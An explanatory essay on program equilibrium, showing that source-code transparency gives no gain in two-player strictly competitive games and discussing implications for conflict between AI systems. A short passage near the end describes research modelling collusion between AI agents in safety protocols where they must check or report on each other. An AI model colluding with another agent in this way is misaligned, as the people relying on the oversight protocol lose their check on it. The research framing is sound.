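# Program equilibrium in strictly competitive games and the limits of source-code transparency

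## Games played by programs that read each other

In game theory, players usually choose without seeing each other's plans. In a program game, each player instead submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's text as input before either acts. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s. Their best-known result is that two self-interested players who would betray each other when choosing blind can cooperate once their programs can read each other. When does reading each other's code help two agents, and when does it make no difference? The question applies to AI systems as well as other software, since one program can inspect another in a way that no person can inspect a rival's intentions. Much of the answer depends on what the agents want, so we start with two small games in which they want very different things.

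### The Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the first game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it out on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or to defect. A payoff matrix lists what every combination pays, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
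|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Robert Axelrod used these numbers in a computer tournament, and Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) call them the conventional values in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* They are material payoffs, which exclude any feelings a player may have about the other's share.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, defecting is Row's best reply, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

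In matching pennies, Even and Odd each lay down a coin. If the coins match, Even wins 1 from Odd; otherwise Odd wins 1 from Even.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Whichever sides the two players show, the loser would have done better by turning the coin over, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires mixed strategies, which are rules that pick among actions with fixed probabilities. Players compare mixed strategies by expected payoff, the average weighted by those probabilities. For example, two players who toss fair coins to choose their moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma each expect (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. If Odd shows heads half the time, Even expects 0 from either heads or tails, and so has no reason to move away from an even split. In the only equilibrium, both players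 toss fair coins and expect 0.

### What a player can guarantee

The minimax payoff is the lowest expected payoff that an opponent can force on a player who makes a best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Column cooperates with probability q, Row's best reply is to defect, which earns 1 + 4q. Column therefore keeps Row's payoff lowest by defecting with certainty, so Row's minimax payoff is 1.

In matching pennies, the order of moves matters when players must choose a definite side of the coin, but not when they can use mixed strategies. With definite choices, Even loses 1 if Odd sees Even's coin first and wins 1 if Even sees Odd's coin first. If Even instead shows heads with probability p, and Odd knows p but not how the coin will fall, Odd's best reply gives Even an expected payoff of −|2p − 1|, which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is one half. By the same arithmetic, Odd can hold Even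 to 0 and no lower.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations always meet in a zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is the other's loss. Write A for the matrix of Row's payoffs, and x and y for the mixed strategies of Row and Column. Then

$$\max_x \min_y x^{T}Ay \;=\; \min_y \max_x x^{T}Ay \;=\; v.$$

The left side is the highest payoff Row can guarantee when Column can reply to x. The middle is the lowest payoff Column can hold Row to when Row can reply to y. The value of the game is v, which is 0 in matching pennies.

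The left side obviously cannot exceed the middle, but the equality is surprising. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) derives it from John Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. Take an equilibrium and let v be Row's payoff in it. Row is making a best reply, so Row cannot earn more than v against Column's strategy. Column is also making a best reply and gains exactly what Row loses, so Column cannot push Row below v against Row's strategy. Row can therefore guarantee v, and Column can stop Row from getting more.

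The theorem is also useful outside zero-sum games. In any two-player game, it applies to one player's payoffs if we assume the opponent wants only to minimise them, so a player's minimax payoff equals the amount that player can secure without any help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row secures 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so each could gain 2 from a better arrangement between them.

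### A program that cooperates with its copy

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a compact definition of the program game. Start from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 submits prog₁ and player 2 submits prog₂. Each program runs with the other as its input and outputs an action or a mixed strategy, and player i receives

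$$u_i\big(\text{prog}_1(\text{prog}_2),\ \text{prog}_2(\text{prog}_1)\big),$$

where u_i is that player's payoff in the original game. The rules must also cover programs that never stop running. One can admit only programs that are certain to halt, or assign a default action to any that do not. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

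If both players submit the natural choice, a program that runs the opponent's code to find out what it will do and replies accordingly, each program simulates the other simulating it and neither ever reaches an answer. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids this regress with a program that compares the two programs' texts instead of predicting the opponent's move. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

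If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Column alone submits a different text, even that of another cooperative program, the comparison fails and Row's program defects. Column then gets 1 − p, where p is the probability that the new program cooperates, so the best deviation reduces Column's payoff from 3 to 1. Column can't get the payoff of 5 that makes defection tempting in the ordinary game, because Row's program would have to cooperate with a defector, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

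The payoffs are unchanged, and defecting still beats cooperating against any fixed action. But Row's action is no longer fixed when Column decides which program to submit, because that choice helps determine it.

Letting the programs read each other's source code makes cooperation possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that defect unconditionally also form a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against either of them. The players still need some way to coordinate on the cooperative equilibrium.

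A program whose input contains only the opponent's text cannot recognise its own copy by storing its full text for comparison, because the stored text would have to contain itself. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solves this with 37 lines of BASIC. The first eighteen are instructions, the next eighteen repeat those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program checks the first half of the opponent's text against the data, and then the second half. Programs in Tennenholtz's programming language do not need this trick, because they can refer directly to both players' texts.

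### Where the idea came from

Several people discovered this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard found only when his own article was about to go to print. Howard took the setting from Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (integers that encode a program's entire text) written on their foreheads. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that Binmore's own analysis rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

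Howard wanted to make sense of an older argument that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reason alike and so make the same decision, and that each should therefore cooperate. By replacing the people with programs, Howard could keep the idea of similarity without the assumptions about rationality. In an imaginary tournament, five copies of the self-recognising program, which Howard called MIRROR, and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With the payoffs above, each MIRROR scores 17 (four games at 3, five at 1) and each defector scores 9. Howard used slightly different payoffs and got 13 against 9.

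In *Computability Restraints*, Rubinstein (1998) presented the same equilibrium as part of a "Turing machine game", named after the standard mathematical model of a computer, and noted that the construction extends to other games. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved a folk theorem, a general result about which payoffs such equilibria can reach.

Two players with the same program still seem to be playing a game, since they receive separate payoffs and each is free to submit a different program. Howard gave another reply to the objection that they are really one player, which also seems right. The programs need not match everywhere, because they could compare only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. One could even write two programs that recognise each other but not themselves.

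The fragility of the program is a more serious problem. Howard already saw that adding a space to one line creates a new type of program, and that the old and new types defect against each other. Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of P would make each of them cooperate, so the system can prove the conditional, and hence P. The argument still works when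 the two programs are written in different programming languages.

Another program, which needs no proofs, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The occasional unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld shows that this program and three proof-based ones all cooperate with each other with suitable settings, while the original copy-detector cooperates with none of them. So programs can cooperate by reading each other's code without being exact copies, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

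### Common interest, pure conflict and spite

All of these programs rely on the fact that both players prefer 3 each to 1 each. In matching pennies, any change that raises Even's expected payoff lowers Odd's by the same amount, so two programs can't cooperate to make both players better off. Games like this are strictly competitive, meaning that the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders (the exact definition also covers preferences over lotteries). The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Most real disputes are also mixed-motive. Two states that both claim a province disagree about who should have it, but usually neither wants a war.

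Which kind of game two agents are in depends on what they care about, though, and the material payoffs settle that only if each agent cares about its own payoff alone. An agent might also want the other side to do badly. The simplest way to write this down is

$$U_i = m_i - \lambda\, m_j,$$

where m_i is the agent's own material payoff, m_j is the other's, and λ is the spite weight. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to how the other fares. At λ = 1 it cares only about the gap between them, and a point taken from the other is worth as much as a point gained. Negative values describe goodwill. Howard considers relatives who add their payoffs together, which amounts to λ = −1, and observes that for them the dilemma disappears.

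Spite in this sense is a preference, but it is easy to confuse with a tactic because both can lead an agent to hurt someone. Tennenholtz's program defects against any program that isn't identical to it, which greatly lowers the other player's payoff. A player with λ = 0 still has good reason to submit it, because the threat of defection gives the other player a reason to cooperate. The difference between spite and tactics shows when harm has no strategic purpose. For example, an agent might choose privately between an outcome that pays each side 3 and one that pays it 2 and the other side 0, with no later consequences. An agent with λ = 0 chooses the first. An agent with λ = ½ values the first at 1.5 and the second at 2, so it gives up one point to reduce the other side's payoff by three. Any agent with λ above one third makes the same choice.

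A program's ranking can depend heavily on whether it is scored by total points or by wins, as Axelrod's first tournament shows. Fifteen programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other 200 times per match, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. The winner was tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy, which cooperates first and then copies the other program's last move. Rapoport and colleagues re-scored the same matches by counting how often each program finished ahead of its opponent. Tit-for-tat came last, without a single win, and a program that had placed eleventh on points came first. Counting wins is cruder than the utility above because it ignores the size of the gap, but like a high λ, it rewards outscoring the opponent.

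This leaves open what programs can achieve by reading each other in strictly competitive games, and how close a given amount of spite brings other games to being strictly competitive.

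## Why reading the opponent's program gains nothing in pure conflict

In every two-player game of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, players who submit programs that can read each other get exactly the payoffs they would get by choosing their moves without that information. The proof is short, and the fact it relies on also limits what programs can do in other games.

### The folk theorem for program games

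The program that cooperates with its copy is one case of a general recipe. Suppose Row and Column would like to play some pair of mixed strategies, x for Row and y for Column. They both submit a program with two instructions:

- If the other player's program is identical to this one, play the agreed strategy (x for Row, y for Column).
- Otherwise, play the mixed strategy that holds the other player to their minimax payoff.

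The players can submit the same text even when x and y differ, because a program in Tennenholtz's language can look up which player it acts for. A player who submits anything else triggers the second instruction and gets at most the minimax payoff. So if x and y give each player at least that much, neither gains by switching.

From this Tennenholtz derived the folk theorem for program games, which states that the payoffs players can get in program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, and feasible if some pair of mixed strategies produces them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, spell out that the players must randomise independently of each other, which rules out some payoffs that would otherwise be feasible.

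The name comes from similar theorems about repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds keeps players to an agreement. Programs allow the same threat in a single encounter, because each can detect a deviation in the other's source code before acting.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's minimax payoff is 1, the theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. For example, there is a program equilibrium in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates only a third of the time. Row then expects 13/3 and Column expects 1, which is no more than Column could secure by defecting.

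Tennenholtz's proof shows that programs can reach all of these payoffs, but it doesn't show the converse, that no program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff. For two players, the converse holds because a player can always submit a constant program, which ignores its input and plays the same mixed strategy against everyone. If that strategy secures the minimax payoff, the player gets at least that much even when the opponent's program reads the constant program, simulates it or proves theorems about it. An equilibrium can't give the player less, because the player would switch to the constant program.

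### The proof for zero-sum games

Let w be Row's payoff in any program equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game with value v. Column's payoff is then −w.

Row could switch to a constant program that plays x\*, the mixed strategy that secures v. Column's program may react to this in any way it likes, but it has to output some strategy, and x\* earns at least v against all of them. Since Row doesn't gain by switching, w ≥ v. Column could likewise switch to a constant program that plays y\*, which secures −v. Since Column doesn't gain by switching either, −w ≥ −v, or w ≤ v. Therefore

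$$w = v.$$

An equilibrium of this kind always exists, because the two constant programs form one. If the payoffs sum to some other constant, the same argument applies after subtracting that constant from one player's payoffs.

Tennenholtz does not state this result, but it also follows directly from the folk theorem. In a zero-sum game the two minimax payoffs are v and −v, and every pair of payoffs sums to zero. The only pair that gives both players at least their minimax payoff is therefore (v, −v).

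The proof doesn't depend on how the programs work. They can compare texts, run simulations or search for proofs, and the players can even pick their programs at random. The proof does need constant programs to be available. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explicitly assume that players can choose constant programs that play a definite action. Here the constant programs must also be able to randomise privately, so that the opponent's program can read the probabilities in x\* but not the result of the draw. The proof also covers programs that never halt if the rules assign them a default action, since x\* secures v against that action too.

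Duclaux and colleagues also prove that transparency can be useless when programs see too little of each other. If each player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent's program observes, then programs can't reward or punish behaviour, and the equilibria with definite actions are the same as in the original game. In pure conflict, by contrast, reading is useless even when both programs see each other's full text.

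Pure conflict also removes the problem of coordinating on an equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that two strategies in an ordinary zero-sum game form an equilibrium exactly when each one secures its player's value. The program game built on a zero-sum game is itself zero-sum, so the same is true of programs. If Row and Column choose programs from different equilibria, both still get their values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, two copy-detecting programs with slightly different texts defect against each other. Players can do even worse in coordination games, where, as *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world is positive-sum?* (2026) points out, players who aim at different equilibria can both fall below their minimax payoffs.

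### A game worth one seventh

The following game shows how an agreement breaks down in pure conflict.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: bottom** | −2, 2 | 1, −1 |

If Row plays top with probability p, Row expects 5p − 2 when Column plays left and 1 − 2p when Column plays right. The two are equal at p = 3/7, where both come to 1/7, and any other p makes one of them smaller. If Column plays left with probability q, Row expects 4q − 1 from top and 1 − 3q from bottom. These are equal at q = 2/7, where both again come to 1/7. So the value of the game is 1/7.

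Suppose the players try to agree on top and left, which gives Row 3 and Column −3. Following the recipe above, each submits a program that plays its part if the other program is a copy of it and punishes otherwise. If Column instead submits a constant program that plays left with probability 2/7, Row's program detects the difference and punishes. Column then expects −1/7, which is 20/7 more than under the agreement. Row's program cannot punish more harshly, because top and bottom both earn exactly 1/7 against Column's mixture.

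More modest agreements fail too. Suppose Row plays top while Column plays left with probability 3/8, so that Row expects to win 1/2. If Column switches to the constant program, it expects to lose only 1/7, which is 5/14 less. If an agreement instead gives Row less than 1/7, Row does better by switching to a constant program that plays top with probability 3/7.

The threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not work in pure conflict. Any agreement that gives one player more than the value of the game leaves the other with less than they would get under punishment, so the threat cannot deter them from breaking it.

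Reading the opponent's program can still help when the opponent chooses badly. If Column submits a constant program that plays left half the time, a program that reads it and picks the best reply will play top and give Row an expected payoff of 1. Column's choice is a mistake, since the 2/7 mixture would have cut the expected loss to 1/7. The theorem concerns equilibria, in which neither player makes such mistakes.

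Real computers also store probabilities with limited precision, as Tennenholtz notes, and this slightly weakens the guarantee. With eight binary digits, the closest Row can get to 3/7 is 110/256. Playing top with that probability guarantees Row 9/64, which is 1/448 less than the game's value.

In the nearest published result that deals directly with zero-sum games, only one player reads the other's program. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, let one player pay to simulate the other before acting. They prove that in a zero-sum game with value v, the simulating player gets at least v and the other gets at most −v, whatever the simulation costs. These are inequalities because a simulation that reveals the opponent's actual move, rather than only its probabilities, can greatly raise the simulating player's payoff in a game like matching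 pennies.

### Why shared lotteries do not help

In Tennenholtz's theorem the players randomise independently, so they cannot achieve some gains in mixed-motive games. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a contest in which each player can fight or relinquish.

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
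| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is the best reply to either action, and it guarantees a player at least 2. Both players would do better on average if they took turns fighting alone, but they play the game only once. If each fights independently with probability f, each expects 10f − 8f². This peaks at 3⅛ when f = 5/8. They can't do better this way because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up. If they could toss a single coin to decide who gives up, each would expect 5.

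Kalai and colleagues show that the players can run such a lottery without a trusted third party. Each player submits a commitment device, which plays much the same role as a program and contains a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposed lotteries are the same, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the fractional part is also uniformly random whatever number the other picks, so the other player can't bias the lottery. If the proposals differ, both players take their fallback actions, which they drew in advance from their minimax strategies.

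A player who proposes a different lottery therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, as in Tennenholtz's construction. With devices like these, two players can reach every individually rational payoff that a lottery over outcomes can produce, including 5 each in the contest. Kalai and colleagues also let each player choose to play the original game without any commitment. No device can react to the action of a player who does this, so the option works like a constant program.

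Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem for programs that simulate each other and share a sequence of random numbers. Such programs can reach any payoffs that a lottery can produce and that give every player strictly more than the minimax payoff. No such payoffs exist in a two-player zero-sum game, so the theorem is vacuous there.

A lottery over outcomes gives each player the average of their payoffs in those outcomes. In the contest, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), which is better for both players than anything they can reach by randomising independently. In the game with value 1/7, the players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome and therefore in every average of outcomes, so a lottery can only shift payoff from one player to the other. If a lottery leaves Row with less than 1/7, Row can submit the constant program that plays top with probability 3/7 whatever the lottery's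 result. This program guarantees Row an expected payoff of at least 1/7 after each result, whatever Column does, and therefore at least 1/7 overall. Column can likewise submit a constant program that holds Row to at most 1/7.

A mediator who randomizes for the players also cannot raise either one's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that in some games this pays both players more than any Nash equilibrium. But Seven (2026) proves in *Correlated optimin* that every correlated equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game pays exactly the game's value.

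### What counts as pure conflict

The payoffs in a game of pure conflict do not have to sum to zero as written. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences, and players can multiply their own by a positive number or add a constant without changing any preference. For example, multiplying Column's payoffs in the game worth 1/7 by 10 and then adding 4 gives this game:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
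|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 3, −26 | −1, 14 |
| **Row: bottom** | −2, 24 | 1, −6 |

The payoffs no longer sum to a constant, but each player's preferences are unchanged. The minimax payoffs are now 1/7 for Row and 18/7 for Column, and every program equilibrium still gives the players these payoffs.

A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players change their mixed strategies, either one expected payoff rises and the other falls or neither changes. Zero-sum games and their rescaled versions meet this condition. No other games do, though this is less obvious. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa relied on this claim in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, and Aumann stated it without proof in a 1987 survey. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found no proof in the literature and supplied two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009).

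Write A for the matrix of Row's payoffs and B for the matrix of Column's losses. Their theorem is that in a strictly competitive game

$$B_{ij} = \lambda A_{ij} + \mu \quad \text{in every cell, for some } \lambda > 0 \text{ and some constant } \mu.$$

This λ is only a scale factor and has nothing to do with spite. One proof goes as follows. A and B must reach their maximums in the same cells. Otherwise, the players could move from a cell where A is at its maximum but B is not to a cell where B is at its maximum, which would raise Column's loss without raising Row's payoff. For the same reason, A and B must reach their minimums in the same cells. Rescale both matrices so that their entries run from 0 to 1, and suppose they still differ. Pick the cell where they differ most, and call that difference D.

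Next, suppose the players gradually shift their mixed strategies from a cell where both matrices are 0 to one where both are 1. Row's expected payoff changes continuously from 0 to 1, so at some point it equals Row's payoff in the cell we picked. Because the game is strictly competitive, Column's expected loss then equals the loss in that cell. The average difference between the matrices, weighted by the players' mixture, is therefore D. But the mixture puts some weight on a cell where the difference is zero, and no cell has a difference larger than D, so the average must be smaller than D. This contradiction means that the rescaled matrices are identical.

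Adler and colleagues need the definition to cover only the lotteries over outcomes that two players can create by randomising independently. The theorem would be much easier to prove if the definition covered every lottery, including those that require a shared coin.

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the result to games with infinitely many actions, as long as each player's expected payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy. In a strictly competitive game, Column's payoff ranks all pairs of strategies in the same order as the negative of Row's payoff. Peter Fishburn and Fred Roberts proved in 1978 that two such payoff functions with the same ranking can differ only in scale and by an added constant, so Column's payoff must be a rescaled version of Row's loss.

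### Games that only look like pure conflict

The definition of strict competition has to cover mixed strategies. Requiring the players to rank the definite outcomes in opposite orders isn't enough, as the following game shows. Each player chooses H, T or S. If neither chooses S, they play matching pennies for a prize of 3, which Row wins if the choices match. If only one player chooses S, the other wins the prize. If both choose S, each gets 2.

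| | Column: H | Column: T | Column: S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: H** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **Row: T** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Row: S** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The only possible payoffs are (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). Row prefers them in that order and Column in the reverse order, so no definite outcome is better for both players than another. Each player can secure an expected payoff of 1.5, and hold the other to 1.5, by choosing between H and T with a fair coin, so the minimax payoffs are 1.5 each. Without readable programs, neither player would choose S, because the coin toss does better than S whatever the opponent does.

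With readable programs, both players can get 2. Each submits the same program, which plays S if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise tosses a fair coin between H and T. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1.5.

This works because the players' preferences over lotteries are not opposed. Both prefer a certain 2 to an even chance of 3 or nothing. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* tests for pure conflict by plotting the payoffs of each outcome, with Row's on one axis and Column's on the other, and checking whether the points all lie on a single downward-sloping line. Here (2, 2) lies above the line through (3, 0) and (0, 3).

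Suppose (S, S) paid each player some other amount k between 0 and 3. The rankings would be opposed for every k, but what the programs can achieve depends on its size:

- If k is above 1.5, readable programs can sustain (S, S), and both players gain.
- If k is exactly 1.5, all payoffs sum to 3 and the game is strictly competitive.
- If k is below 1.5, the game is not strictly competitive, but reading still gains nothing, because no outcome or mixture of outcomes pays both players more than 1.5.

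Strict competition guarantees that reading the opponent's program is useless, but reading it can be useless in other games too. Its usefulness depends on whether the players can find an outcome they both prefer to their minimax payoffs.

Khan and colleagues warn that even if two players rank the definite outcomes of a game in opposite orders, their rankings may no longer be opposed once they can randomise. Adler and colleagues mention a definition that covers only choices made without randomising, and call it a proper generalisation, "albeit of no interest". The difference matters for program games because in the H, T, S game it determines whether both players can gain by reading each other's code.

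It is also not enough for a game to have the same best replies as a zero-sum game. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. A lone cooperator gets −1 while the defector gets 3. Now subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
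|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The new game is zero-sum. When the players choose independently, the subtraction doesn't change what they should do, because Row can't influence whether Column cooperates. Tewolde (2021) proves in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that, among transformations applied to each payoff separately, only such changes, rescaling, and combinations of the two preserve the Nash equilibria of every game.

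When players submit readable programs, however, the subtraction changes which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Whether Column cooperates now depends on Row's program, so Row can no longer treat an amount that depends on Column's action as fixed. Programs can sustain mutual cooperation in the original game, which gives each player 2, but every program equilibrium of the zero-sum version gives each player 0.

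Moulin and Vial called games with this kind of equivalence "strategically zero-sum" in 1978. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) shows that results about how players learn zero-sum games extend to this wider class. The result that reading the opponent's program gains nothing does not extend to it.

### Why the result needs exactly two players

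With three players, reading another player's program can help even when the payoffs always sum to the same amount. For example, we can add a player called Third to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Third makes no choices and receives 6 minus the sum of Row's and Column's payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 5, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 4 |

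Row and Column face the same choice as before. If they choose blind, they both defect and Third gets 4. If they submit programs that cooperate with copies of themselves, they get 3 each and Third gets nothing.

The proof fails with three players because the amounts they can each secure no longer add up to the total. Row and Column can secure 1 each and Third can secure nothing, which leaves 4 of the 6 points available to whoever can make an agreement. With two players, von Neumann's theorem ensures that the amounts add up to the total.

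Shared lotteries also become useful. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and Third pays 1, which Row and Column split equally, whenever all three coins match. If Row and Column toss separate fair coins, Third loses a quarter of the time. If they both show the result of a single toss, Third loses half the time. So a player's minimax payoff in a game with more than two players depends on whether the other players can coordinate their randomness. Cooper and colleagues define it assuming they can't. Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to more than two players by letting the others choose a punishment through a joint lottery.

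Even without programs, games with more than two players lack some of the features that make two-player conflict predictable. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues study networks of players who each play two-player games with their neighbours, with payoffs that sum to zero across the network. They find that such a game can have several equilibria that give the same player different payoffs.

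The third player need not be a competitor in the ordinary sense. Duclaux and colleagues consider safety protocols in which AI agents must check or report on each other. They treat collusion between two such agents as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to report the other. Here the third player is the people who rely on the protocol, and they lose when the agents collude.

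## Three views of what the result means for AI systems

Two agents gain nothing by reading each other's programs when their interests are exactly opposed, but few disputes are like that. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems draw three different lessons from this:

- Pure conflict is an extreme case. Agents that share any interest, and that can inspect each other and make binding commitments, have a peaceful equilibrium available.
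- Spite makes conflict more likely long before interests are completely opposed.
- Agents may fail to reach a peaceful equilibrium even when one exists.

People often hold more than one of these views. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argues for parts of all three. (AGIs are artificial general intelligences, AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

### Common interest leaves room for peace

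Clifton starts from the old puzzle of why rational enemies fight, destroying things both sides value, instead of finding a settlement that leaves both better off. Clifton calls a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome, and extends the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 list of reasons why rational states fight anyway.

One reason is private information. Country A may not know how strong country B is, and may risk a fight because it thinks B is likely enough to give in. Another is that the agents can't commit, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A country may attack a rival that is about to become stronger, because the rival can't credibly promise to stay weak. Two countries may want to hold a lottery for a holy site that they can't divide, but the loser has no reason to honour the result.

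Agents that know everything relevant and can commit may still fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants that arrange a meeting for the people they represent:

| | Assistant 2: slot 1 | Assistant 2: slot 2 | Assistant 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
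| **Assistant 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Assistant 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides would rather meet in any slot than not meet, but they won't meet if each assistant insists on its own side's favourite.

The case for optimism is that AI systems could remove the first two causes. Clifton relies on Kalai and colleagues' theorem about agents that can make conditional commitments and share a lottery. If fighting is an equilibrium, it gives each agent at least its minimax payoff, so by the theorem any settlement that both prefer to fighting can also be an equilibrium. Agents that also have full information therefore always have an equilibrium that avoids costly conflict.

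Such commitments can greatly increase both agents' payoffs, as an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. If they tie, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the same incentive exists at every level until both choose 0 and get 2, even though they want almost the same thing. Readable programs could keep both at 7, because either player can hold a deviator to at most 2 by choosing 0.

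Clifton thinks AGIs may be much better than people at inspection and commitment. An AGI could let an opponent examine copies of it until the opponent understood its commitments. AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

The remaining conflicts are not costly in Clifton's sense, because at least one agent prefers fighting to every settlement the other would accept. Clifton's examples are a purely spiteful agent, which acts as if its only goal were to minimise the other's utility, and an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish the other indefinitely than accept any settlement except its own favourite. Pure spite on one side is enough to make the game zero-sum, because the spiteful agent's payoff is then the negative of the other's, so the proof about program games applies in full. Clifton judges such cases "prima facie quite unlikely".

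### Revealing a secret on conditions

Agents with private information may have good reasons to hide it, so being able to disclose it doesn't by itself solve the information problem. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) analyses a dispute over a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share. If country 2 refuses, they fight, the winner takes the whole territory and both suffer losses from the fighting.

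Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and that country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 then accepts any share of at least 0.6, and a weak one any share of at least 0.2. Country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability 0.6. If it offers 0.6, it gets peace for certain and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and expects 0.2 from a war when country 2 is strong. The low offer gives country 1 an average of 0.44, so it makes that offer and war breaks out with probability 0.6.

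In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country 2 is better off refusing an inspection and fighting, even though the inspection would prove its strength. Inspectors who measure the army also discover a weak point, which country 1 can profitably attack. Country 2 expects 0.6 from war, and after an inspection country 1 would offer it exactly 0.6 and then attack the weak point. If an inspection revealed only the army's strength, a strong country 2 might agree to it. Refusing would then be a sign of weakness, and country 1 would learn the truth either way.

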